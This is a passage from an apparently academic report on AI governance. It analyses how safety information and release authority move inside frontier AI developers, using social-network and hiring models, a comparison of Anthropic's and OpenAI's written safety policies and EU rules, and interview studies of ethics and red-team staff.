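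Granovetter's reasoning implies that someone who is the only link between two groups cannot be close to people in both, because her friends in one group would meet her friends in the other and form new links. She is therefore probably on the edge of at least one group, and may have few close colleagues to defend her in a dispute. But at an AI developer, confidentiality rules can stop an employee's colleagues from talking to an evaluator, even if she is close to both. The only link could then be a close working relationship, which Granovetter thought unlikely in ordinary social life.

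Suppose a developer has an evaluation team of 20 and an outside evaluator has a staff of 15. Everyone talks to everyone else in their own group, but only one member of the developer's team talks to anyone at the evaluator. If she leaves, the other 19 lose their only route to the 15 outsiders, which breaks 285 possible connections (19 × 15). A second team member with a contact at the evaluator would have preserved them all. By contrast, if two of the remaining 19 stop speaking to each other, nobody is cut off, because they can still hear each other's news from the rest of the team.

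In the electronics company Burt studied, routes that bypassed headquarters existed but were longer. Among its 89 most senior supply-chain staff, only 15 of 514 connections linked managers in different business units. Most of the others were within a unit or involved headquarters. When Burt removed the headquarters managers from the network map, the average distance between two people rose from 3.2 steps to 5.2. If a warning has a 0.8 probability of being passed on at each step, 51% of warnings would get through a three-step route and 33% would get through a five-step route.

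OpenAI lost a liaison in October 2026, when it dismissed its contact with the evaluator METR. The theory predicts that such a loss changes little if several colleagues also know the evaluator well. If none do, the evaluator may still receive every document its contract specifies, but it will stop hearing about things nobody thought to include, such as a test that staff have begun to distrust. Granovetter points out that people who change jobs connect their old workplace with their new one, so a researcher who moves from a developer to an evaluator may create a new bridge between them, as far as her confidentiality agreement allows.

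### Referrals and lasting imbalance

*Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) defines homophily as the principle that similar people have contact more often than dissimilar people, and it separates two sources of homophily. Baseline homophily comes from the mix of people available. For example, if 80% of an office went to the same few universities, about 80% of randomly chosen office friends will have gone there too. Inbreeding homophily is any similarity beyond that baseline. In a national survey of American adults, only 8% of those with at least two confidants named someone of another race, less than one seventh of the diversity that random choice would have produced.

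McPherson and colleagues also distinguish similarity of status, such as education or sex, from similarity of values and beliefs. The second kind could directly affect a safety team's work. If staff mostly recommend people who share their view of how dangerous AI is, the team may notice the failures it expects more quickly than other failures.

Referrals can carry an existing imbalance into new hiring. Suppose that 80% of a developer's safety staff belong to group A, perhaps graduates of those few universities, and 20% to group B. Qualified applicants are split evenly between the two groups. The developer fills half its posts from open applications and half through referrals, and staff in both groups refer someone from their own group 90% of the time. Group A then supplies 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the referred hires and 50% of the others, or 62% of all new hires.

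Group A is still ahead, but by less than before. If its share of the staff is s, its share of the next hires is 0.3 + 0.4s. This is lower than s whenever s is above 0.5, so each round of hiring brings the staff closer to an even split. If a fifth of each group leaves each year, A's share takes about 14 years to fall from 80% to 55%, compared with about 8 years without referrals. Homophily that is equally strong in both groups therefore slows the move to an even split but does not prevent it, because members of group B also bring in people like themselves.

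Homophily may not be equally strong in both groups. Group B is only 20% of the staff, so its members can name someone from their own group 90% of the time only if they know many suitable people outside the organisation. Research reviewed by McPherson and colleagues found that members of racial minorities in mostly white workplaces looked outside their organisation for some of their friends, but had much more mixed networks for advice and support than their white colleagues. If B's members name their own group only 60% of the time while A's members still do so 90% of the time, the staff never becomes balanced. Other asymmetries between the groups have a similar effect.

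| Change to the example | Share of group A in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| B staff name their own group 60% of the time | 60% |
| Each A employee makes three times as many referrals as each B employee | 64% |
| A founding group, 80% A, never leaves and makes half of all referrals | 57.5% of the other staff |

Seniority matters in the last two cases, because managers may ask senior people for names more often. But a rule that only senior staff may refer candidates would not by itself sustain the imbalance. If both groups were promoted at the same rate, the senior ranks would also approach 50%, but later. The imbalance lasts if members of group A are promoted faster, or if the first people in senior posts keep them.

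Opportunity hoarding might be one reason chances stay unequal. Tilly (2001) uses the term in *Past and Future Inequalities* for an in-group keeping a valuable resource for its own members. His example is a group of Southeast Asian spice merchants from one ethnic and religious community who dominate the trade in their product. Tilly's earlier definition, quoted in *Durable inequalities* (2012), also requires that the resource be renewable, be open to monopoly, and support the network that controls it.

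Experience with confidential test results fits this description quite well. Each new AI model renews the supply, and people can usually get this experience only by working for a developer or one of its evaluators. If a developer requires it for its next safety post, outsiders cannot get the job, even if the developer advertises it widely and nobody intends to exclude them. Grusky explains in *Book Review of Durable Inequality (by Charles Tilly)* that, in Tilly's account, managers recruit through existing networks because this is cheaper than building a new way to find people. Grusky doubts that the idea needed a new name, since other sociologists had already written about how groups monopolise occupations.

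Cumulative advantage is another way for an early lead to last. For example, the sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, which helps them do more work and become better known still. Similarly, a researcher at an AI developer who once sat on a release committee might seem the natural choice for the next one, mainly because she sat on the first.

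Suppose two equally able researchers compete for ten such appointments, one after another. Each starts with one point and gains another for every appointment she gets. Her chance of getting the next appointment equals her share of all the points so far. Every split of the ten appointments is then equally likely, and there is a 55% chance that one of the two gets at least eight. If a coin toss decided each appointment, that chance would be 11%.

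The same rule has a different effect on groups from the referral example. If group A starts with four points and group B with one, A can expect to receive 80% of all later appointments, however many there are. Nothing pulls the share back towards 50%, because the rule is based only on past appointments, not on the mix of qualified applicants. Real employers' choices depend partly on both, and a developer that filled even some of its senior safety posts without regard to previous posts would slowly reduce A's early lead.

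### Trust and scarce skill as a rival explanation

Closed hiring may also be a sensible response to the work. Someone who tests whether an AI model can help to make a biological weapon may see dangerous instructions. An employer cannot learn from a CV whether a candidate will keep them secret, but a former colleague may know. Granovetter similarly argues that people are more likely to trust a political leader if they know someone who can vouch for the leader from personal experience.

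A developer can learn a lot about a candidate from a recommendation. Suppose that 4% of qualified candidates would leak a sensitive result, and that former colleagues refuse to vouch for three quarters of them and for a tenth of the trustworthy candidates. Only about 1.1% of the candidates they do vouch for would leak. But if people recommend their friends regardless of what they know about them, the figure stays at 4% and the developer gains nothing by excluding strangers.

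Closed networks may also help after hiring. Burt argues elsewhere that brokers find valuable opportunities but that a closely connected group can be critical to using them. He also notes in his study of managers that complicated knowledge moves fairly easily between people with strong ties in a dense network. A team with two days to interpret an ambiguous test result might well work better if its members already know one another.

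A shortage of skilled people could produce the same pattern without any concern about secrecy. If only a few dozen people can design a certain kind of test, most of them will have met, and almost any hire will look like a referral between friends. Tilly regards selection by individual merit as a special case that requires clear criteria, central monitoring and extensive differences among candidates and among posts. A developer that fills a handful of unusual safety posts a year may not meet those conditions, even if it wants to be fair.

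To separate skill and trust from opportunity hoarding as explanations for closed hiring, a researcher would need records of everyone who applied, how they heard of the post, and how they did on a sample of real work marked by assessors who couldn't see their names. If skill explains closed hiring, candidates with the same marks should have about the same chance of a job, whether or not they know anyone inside. If those with contacts still have an advantage, it could reflect trust, so the researcher would also need to know how well each referrer knew the candidate. A developer that cares about trust should give more weight to a recommendation from a former supervisor with an unfamiliar background than to one from a fellow graduate who met the candidate once at a conference. Under opportunity hoarding, the fellow graduate's recommendation might count for as much or more.

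Comparing posts would also help separate trust from scarce skill as explanations. The need for trust gives a developer much more reason to restrict hiring for the team that handles dangerous biological results than for staff who write public safety reports. If both kinds of post go to the same circle, trust is a poor explanation, though scarce skill might still account for it. Skill would become a weaker explanation if many more people trained in the relevant methods and the developer kept hiring from the same circle.

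Performance after hiring is harder to interpret. If referrals help the developer judge candidates, referred staff should do at least as well as others in the same posts. If the developer demands more of outsiders, the few it hires should do better than their referred colleagues. But leaks are rare, so a small team could go years without one however it hires. Managers who favour people like themselves may also rate their work more highly, though assessing work without names would avoid that bias.

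The strongest test would be an experiment in which a developer chose at random which safety posts to advertise openly and which to fill by referral, gave everyone it hired the same security checks, and compared the results over several years. Without such an experiment, researchers can ask safety staff how they heard of their jobs and who recommended them, but this will leave out unsuccessful applicants unless the developer shares its hiring records.

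## What developers' written policies say

Outsiders rarely see the notes and minutes behind a release decision, but most large developers publish a safety policy in which they promise to test their models for severe risks and explain who will judge the results. These policies are good evidence of who formally has authority, but weaker evidence of who actually decides.

Some developers now have two of these documents. One is a voluntary policy, which the company can change. The other describes how the company complies with new laws, mainly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published its compliance document on 28 May 2026 and described its voluntary policy as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The voluntary policies contain most of the detail about who decides.

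### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Its main procedure concerns the Risk Report, in which Anthropic periodically explains its models' risks and how it decided to proceed. Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments.

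The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what happens to any development or deployment plans that depend on it. After approving the report, they must promptly share it, their decisions and the internal comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The LTBT is a body of trustees outside Anthropic's management with powers over its board and some safety reviews.

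Sending the comments with the report partly remedies structural secrecy, because directors can see what staff objected to even if the two executives disagreed with the objections. But the policy does not specify whether directors get every comment in its original wording or only a summary.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve a Risk Report only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a developer's models add little risk because other developers' models already pose the same risk. For example, Anthropic might find that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but release it because three competitors already sell models that could help just as much. A company in a race could use this argument to justify almost any release, which may be why Anthropic requires more people to approve these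 reports.

The policy does not state who judges whether the argument has played a major role, but it makes the RSO responsible for judgement calls about how to interpret it. The RSO may therefore decide whether the RSO and the chief executive keep the final say. Directors could object after reading the report, but the two executives would already have approved it by then.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on version 3.0 of the policy, counted "veto points" for the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust on big advances in capability among the commitments that seemed to matter most. Version 3.4 gives them a veto over a Risk Report only when the case depends heavily on other developers' risks. Regardless of the safety policy, a board can dismiss a chief executive or order a delay under ordinary company law.

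The policy requires both executives to approve the report, which suggests that either could block it, but it contains no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. It also does not specify who appoints or dismisses the RSO, or whether the RSO may also hold a job that depends on releasing models quickly. An RSO who reported to the chief executive and also ran a research division would have the same formal authority as one with no other duties, but would probably be less free to use it.

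### When the board hears about a release

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each new model. Each report covers the models in use on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Suppose a report published on 31 January has a coverage date of 1 January, and Anthropic releases a new model on 2 January. If the next report comes out on 31 July, the public will have used the model for almost seven months before Anthropic has to cover it in a Risk Report.

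Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. But the approval procedure, including notice to the board, applies to Risk Reports, not to these analyses. The RSO's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions, so at least one senior person should consider a risky release before it happens. Directors may well hear about a major launch in advance, but the policy does not guarantee it.

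The LTBT has a better claim to early information than the board, because Anthropic promises to brief it regularly on model training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses. Anthropic (2026) added this requirement in April 2026, in version 3.2 of the policy. The same version also let the LTBT request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped fixing its evaluations in advance, explaining that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The change gave testers more freedom to follow up surprising results, which Aghion and Tirole would expect to make them investigate harder. Directors also no longer choose, even indirectly, the tests that produce the evidence they later read.

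### The 200-employee rule

Before July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share the unredacted Risk Report with all "regular-clearance" staff, a category the policy does not define. Version 3.4 of the policy requires the company to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. Other regular-clearance staff receive a version with minimal redactions, and the public receives a version that may leave out more.

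Anthropic said that some information might be important to the risk assessment but also "highly sensitive to the point of meriting greater internal compartmentalization", meaning that only staff whom the company judges to need the information can see it. It said this was especially relevant because the company was continuing to grow. It did not give an example of such information.

The old rule covered a whole class of staff, so the number of readers grew with the company, while the new rule sets a minimum number. Two hundred readers are 10% of a company of 2,000 people but 2.5% of a company of 8,000. Anthropic can still share the report more widely than the new rule requires, but it no longer commits to doing so.

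The policy also does not specify who chooses the 200 readers or which teams they come from. Suppose ten people in a company of 4,000 know enough about a particular test to spot a mistake in a redacted passage. If the company picked its 200 readers at random, there would be a 60% chance that none of the ten was among them (0.95¹⁰). Anthropic presumably does not choose at random. A list chosen to include the relevant specialists would be much better than a random one, though a list of senior managers might be even less likely to include anyone who could spot the mistake.

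These readers are also a check on what the public can see. Anthropic must get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that an outside safety researcher could not tell from it whether to agree with Anthropic's conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can make that judgement. Staff who have read the full report cannot, but the policy notes that they are in a position to raise concerns if they think the public version leaves out too much. Under the new rule, fewer employees are guaranteed to be able to compare the two versions.

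Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason. It makes no such promise about the version for regular-clearance staff. As in Sobel's disclosure models, readers can learn something from a gap only if they know about it. An employee could still work out roughly what is missing from the staff version by checking which passages are marked as redacted in the public one.

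### Reporting a breach of the policy

Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and the options must include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record its findings and protect the employee from retaliation.

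The board gets a quarterly update on all reports of possible breaches, including unfounded ones. If an investigation confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public. The policy also restricts agreements that bar people from criticising the company. Anthropic may not use them in a way that could discourage current or former employees, or job candidates, from raising safety concerns in public.

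Anthropic issued a more detailed reporting and anti-retaliation policy to staff in February 2026 and published it in March. The policy added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This could help employees who are unsure of the rules, since they could get an answer without accusing a colleague.

These channels address two of the reasons Morrison and Milliken give for employees' silence. Anonymity reduces the fear of punishment, and the duty to investigate gives employees some reason to think a report will make a difference. But the channels are for reporting breaches of the policy, so an engineer who thinks a test was too weak to detect a dangerous ability may have nothing to report if colleagues ran it properly and on time. The engineer would have to raise the concern in the round of internal comments or persuade a manager.

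OpenAI's staff can also report possible violations of its safety policy or raise concerns about how the company applies it. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports and to take corrective action where it confirms them. A separate policy on raising concerns gives the details. The safety policy itself has no equivalent of Anthropic's quarterly updates to the board.

### OpenAI's committee and chief executive

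OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) gives a committee an advisory role and leaves decisions to the chief executive. In May 2026, OpenAI still referred readers to this version for details of its decision-making.

Before deployment, every model covered by the framework goes through a set of automated tests. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The framework does not specify which staff. In the earlier trial version, OpenAI gave its Preparedness team the job of reporting to the committee.

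The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not reached a capability threshold, or recommend more detailed research, such as tests by outside experts or laboratory studies. If the model has reached a threshold, the SAG also considers a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or call for stronger safeguards or a different kind of release. OpenAI expects the SAG to keep any further demands as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the severe risks.

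The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept or reject the SAG's advice. OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". But the SAG itself approves the descriptions of how each kind of severe harm might happen, and it decides whether the framework applies to a model in ambiguous cases. The second power may matter a lot, because a model outside the framework needs no Capabilities Report.

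OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Members serve for one year and can be reappointed, and the chair makes the group's final decisions when needed. If the chief executive picks people whose aims are similar to the chief executive's own, Crawford and Sobel's model suggests that they can give more precise advice, but they may also be less likely to oppose a launch. A member who often opposes launches can stay on after the year only if reappointed by the leaders whose plans they opposed.

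The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's board sits above the chief executive. Under the framework, the SSC can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports from the leadership. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. When OpenAI made the SSC an independent board committee, it said company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases.

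The SSC can also require a delay, but the framework sets no deadline for briefing its members. The SSC can ask for a particular report if it knows enough to do so. Otherwise, like the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, it depends mainly on the people it oversees for information.

Any OpenAI employee can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. This policy covers more staff than Anthropic's but entitles them to less information. Anthropic must send its report to staff, whereas OpenAI only has to provide the summary on request, and employees who don't know that a model is under review are unlikely to ask.

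In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI committed to halting further development of any model that reached the "Critical" threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold. GPT-6 Astra reached it for cybersecurity in 2026, so the rules for such models, including who approves their development, may have changed since.

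OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document of May 2026, assigns oversight of severe risks for EU purposes to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the company's most capable models in the EU. The SSC is part of a different board, that of the OpenAI Foundation. Directors of two organisations can therefore be responsible for overseeing the same model, and the document contains no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

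The two OpenAI documents also define severe harm differently. The voluntary policy covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A risk could therefore be too small for the voluntary policy but large enough to require an assessment under the legal document.

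| | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (April 2025 and May 2026 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the assessment | Internal subject experts | Staff, with no team named |
| Who advises | Internal commenters and usually outside experts | The SAG, which may ask for independent opinions |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the RSO | The chief executive or a designated person |
| Who hears about the decision | The board and the LTBT, promptly after approval of a Risk Report | The SSC, with no fixed time |
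| When the board must approve | When comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role | Never in advance, but it can reverse a decision |
| Which staff can read the results | At least 200 get the full report, and other regular-clearance staff get one with minimal redactions | Any employee can request a summary, within limits |
| Who approves changes to the voluntary policy | The board, in consultation with the LTBT | The leadership, after a recommendation from the SAG |

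Suppose an evaluation engineer finds two weeks before a launch that a model is much better at designing toxins than anyone expected. At OpenAI, the finding should go into the Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group could recommend a delay. The chief executive could launch anyway, and the Safety and Security Committee could step in if it knew about the problem. At Anthropic, the finding should reach the Responsible Scaling Officer, who must approve relevant deployment decisions. If the next Risk Report was two months away, the policy would not require anyone to tell the board before then. Neither policy gives the engineer a general right to take the finding to the directors.

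### Models that only the company uses

Developers can let staff use a model before releasing it publicly, and Anthropic's policy covers some of this internal use. Its Risk Reports must include any internally deployed model that Anthropic judges could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report, either from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings or from automated research. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this threshold. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

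These rules mostly take effect after staff have started using the model. The next Risk Report must describe how Anthropic decided to deploy such a model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable, but the policy does not require Anthropic to notify the board before deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on a review process before internal deployment, so the company has a procedure that its policy does not set out.

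The rules can also bring an unreleased model to public attention. The August report covers one that Anthropic calls Model 2 and plans to use only internally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that Anthropic described it as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Without such a report, outsiders might not have known that the model existed.

OpenAI's voluntary policy covers AI agents that only its own staff use, if the agents are a substantial advance on earlier systems. It also requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal deployment of a model that reaches the "High" threshold for cybersecurity. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The legal document is narrower, covering internal use only "in some cases" and only for risks that come from a model getting around oversight.

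Anthropic also has a legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complaining that this framework is weaker than the voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, outsiders have to rely on the voluntary policy for commitments on internal deployment, and Anthropic can change that policy. The policy might still influence what Anthropic does, but a regulator would have less to enforce.

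### The EU's rule on allocating responsibility

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer can use the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

In that chapter's eighth commitment, signatories promise to define who is responsible for managing systemic risks, the Code's term for the most serious large-scale harms, at every level of the organisation. They also promise to give those people adequate resources and to promote a healthy attitude to risk among staff. The Code distinguishes four kinds of responsibility:

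- Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk. A committee of the board could do this.
- Ownership means managing the risks themselves. Suitable executives could do this, with operational managers under them.
- Support and monitoring means helping the owners of the risks and checking on their work. A chief risk officer could do this.
- Assurance means checking whether the whole system works and reporting to the board or another independent body. An internal auditor could do this.

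The Code lets companies adapt this division to their own structure. But in the arrangement it treats as sufficient, the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. Anthropic's policy does not require this of the RSO, and OpenAI's does not require it of SAG members. Either company might still meet the condition in practice or satisfy the Code in another way.

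OpenAI's legal document assigns oversight to the board of its Irish company but does not assign the other three responsibilities to particular posts. The document is a public summary of a longer safety and security framework that OpenAI keeps for the Code, and the full version may name those posts. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office access to the full framework, so its officials may know more about who does what inside OpenAI than many of the company's employees do.

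The eighth commitment covers people and their posts, but it does not specify when those people are told about a release. A developer could assign all four responsibilities and still brief its directors only after a launch. An internal auditor in the assurance role might help to reveal this by comparing the dates of the briefing and the release.

### Five other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published safety frameworks in 2025, most of which devoted less space to internal decisions than Anthropic's or OpenAI's did. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 editions are better evidence of how each company first divided authority than of its current rules.

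Microsoft and Amazon came closest to naming decision-makers. Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, staff document a model's capabilities and safeguards and make a recommendation, and the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. If a model crosses a critical threshold, Amazon's framework of the same month requires the evaluation team to report it to the senior vice-president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel.

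Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, describes a "leadership team" that can approve a release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Research and product teams review the remaining risk first, with reviewers from other fields where necessary. Meta did not list the leadership team's members, so readers cannot tell whether safety is the main job of anyone on it.

Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, the "appropriate corporate governance body" decides on the general release of a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. The framework gives examples of such bodies, including the company's AGI Safety Council, but does not specify which body makes which kind of decision. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

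xAI took another approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It planned to appoint a "risk owner" for each major area, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. This shows whom to ask about a particular danger. It is less helpful for finding out who decides when one risk owner is worried and the others are not.

Vague wording can be innocent, since large companies reorganise often and a policy that named a particular committee might be out of date within months. But it also makes a breach harder to prove. If Amazon's evaluators failed to tell the chief security officer about a dangerous result, an investigator could show that they had breached the framework. It would be much harder to show that Google DeepMind had used an inappropriate governance body.

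### Policies and practice

Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that developers' policies will look more alike than their decisions do. The policies have a lot in common, and some of the borrowing is explicit. OpenAI acknowledged that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports paralleled Anthropic's, and that its criteria for which dangers to track drew partly on Meta's. The evaluator METR (2025) drew mainly on the EU Code to write an example safety framework for a hypothetical developer, with placeholders to fill in.

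This similarity is only weak evidence that the policies are for show. Companies with the same problem may sensibly copy a good solution, and laws that require the same things will produce similar documents. Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in who can block a release, which is hard to explain by imitation alone.

The LTBT's trustees have been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report since April 2026, but thezvi notes that they had not done so for the August report. The written policy doesn't show why. They may have been satisfied with the report, or they may have lacked the time or information to know what to ask for.

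Anthropic has also reported breaking its own rules. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and that tests in one area were not designed to provide the required safety margin. The company judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous. Its new policy, which does not mention these breaches, lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, and removed the rule about the safety margin because the company's methods could not yet predict one with confidence.

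In other cases a company does more than its policy requires. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. Version 3.4 of its policy has no provision for them, so Anthropic can end the arrangement without breaking the policy. Amodei describes such voluntary measures as steps that the company hopes to formalise over time.

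Even a well-drafted rule stops protecting people if the developer removes it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 replaced this with a commitment that depends partly on what competitors do. The post of Responsible Scaling Officer, by contrast, has existed since the first version. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, although it described some of the changes as minor.

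Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy, so the executives who decide on releases cannot loosen it alone. OpenAI's leadership can change the Preparedness Framework after hearing from the SAG, whose members it appoints. The leadership has to present material changes in the legal document to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", which does not clearly require their consent.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewers could check, for example, whether the board received a Risk Report promptly and whether 200 employees had access to the full text. They do not judge whether the resulting decisions were right, and the policy does not require Anthropic to publish their findings.

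## What interviews, surveys and workforce data show

Written policies don't show who has real authority over a release. Aghion and Tirole suggested finding out by asking the people involved. Researchers have done this at technology companies since at least 2019, but mostly with staff who worked on problems such as unfair or abusive AI products, usually called AI ethics or responsible AI. Far less is known about staff who work on catastrophic risks.

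### Ethics staff and product managers

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Fifteen had some responsibility for ethics, and the other two were outspoken employees without supervisory duties. Many struggled to work out where ethics belonged in the hierarchy and whether the person in charge of it should report to a technical executive, the chief lawyer or someone else. They also felt they could introduce only practices that did not hurt profits. A senior research leader said that if a review process looked like a pointless roadblock, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to".

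For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Fourteen worked alone on responsible AI, and 11 did so as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Several said their seniority got colleagues to listen to their concerns. One volunteer, a data scientist, had noticed ethical problems but found it hard to get managers and the responsible-AI team to talk to each other.

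*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest account of who made the decisions. It draws on interviews with 25 people, mainly current or former ethics staff at companies with at least 6,000 employees. Product managers controlled the time, money and people needed to fix a problem. Ethics staff could recommend a change but usually could not require one, and product teams often consulted them only after training a model, when changes would delay the launch. Colleagues were rarely hostile, but they tended to agree with a recommendation and then say there was no time for it.

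Ethics staff therefore had little real authority, even though they knew more than product managers about possible harms. Product managers could go ahead without the ethics staff's information, unlike the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, who relies on the expert's.

Ethics staff made up for this with persuasion and personal contacts. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Rakova and colleagues also found that information about responsible AI spread through personal relationships. This fits Burt's view that people with contacts in several groups are listened to more, but relying on relationships also made ethics staff's influence fragile. Companies reorganised so often that one intern had three bosses in three months, and each reorganisation could cut ethics staff off from the people they relied on. Ali and colleagues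 asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

Raising a concern could also damage a career. Companies promoted people for meeting launch dates and financial targets and gave little weight to ethics work. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before or after a launch and to have no protection if he had to become a whistleblower. Some interviewees thought the risk was greater for women and members of racial minorities, who were often the most committed to ethics work.

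These samples may be unrepresentative in either direction. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or unusually secure in their jobs. Ali's and Rakova's teams also asked participants to suggest others, so some interviewees probably knew one another and had already compared complaints. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, which makes successes hard to see.

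### Catastrophic-risk teams

Frontier developers have given their safety staff some of what these ethics staff wanted. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies require a formal review of severe risks, while only a small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described a mandatory review in which a committee had to approve sensitive products. The two policies also set thresholds for dangerous abilities, whereas engineers who asked ethics staff how fair a model had to be often got no clear answer.

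Other conditions are similar at frontier developers. They also compete to launch products, safety is also hard to measure, and OpenAI's chief executive can reject the safety committee's advice. At a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues, several groups recommended that people at many levels of a company have vetoes that nobody could overrule. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's policy goes that far.

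*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) is a more recent study and covers work closer to the testing of frontier models. It reports interviews with 17 people in China who did or managed red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave. Six worked inside technology companies, and most of the others were university researchers, contractors or people on government projects. Eleven described testing that started only after developers had built the software. One interviewee recalled that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that the red team should let the defending engineers win, to avoid trouble later.

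The testers also had low status. More than half had less than a year's experience. One government project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Even if such a tester finds a serious flaw, a senior engineer can easily dismiss it. The problem may be smaller at frontier developers, which use more experienced people for at least some tests. Anthropic, for example, recruited biologists for Mythos 5.1.

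One tester told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how their coworkers trained a model tend to look for the faults they would expect from that training, and become less creative. Burt would expect this of people in a closely connected group. This is a reason to use outside testers even when a developer's own staff are skilled and honest.

No interview study of catastrophic-risk staff at frontier developers appears to have been published. The most useful study would follow a single release and separately ask an evaluation engineer, a committee member, a product manager and a director what they knew on particular dates. Researchers could then see where information stopped being passed on, which they cannot do by interviewing only the people who feel ignored.

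### What experts say developers should do

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what developers should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). They invited 92 people in April and May 2023 and received 51 responses, 25 of them from developers' staff. Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

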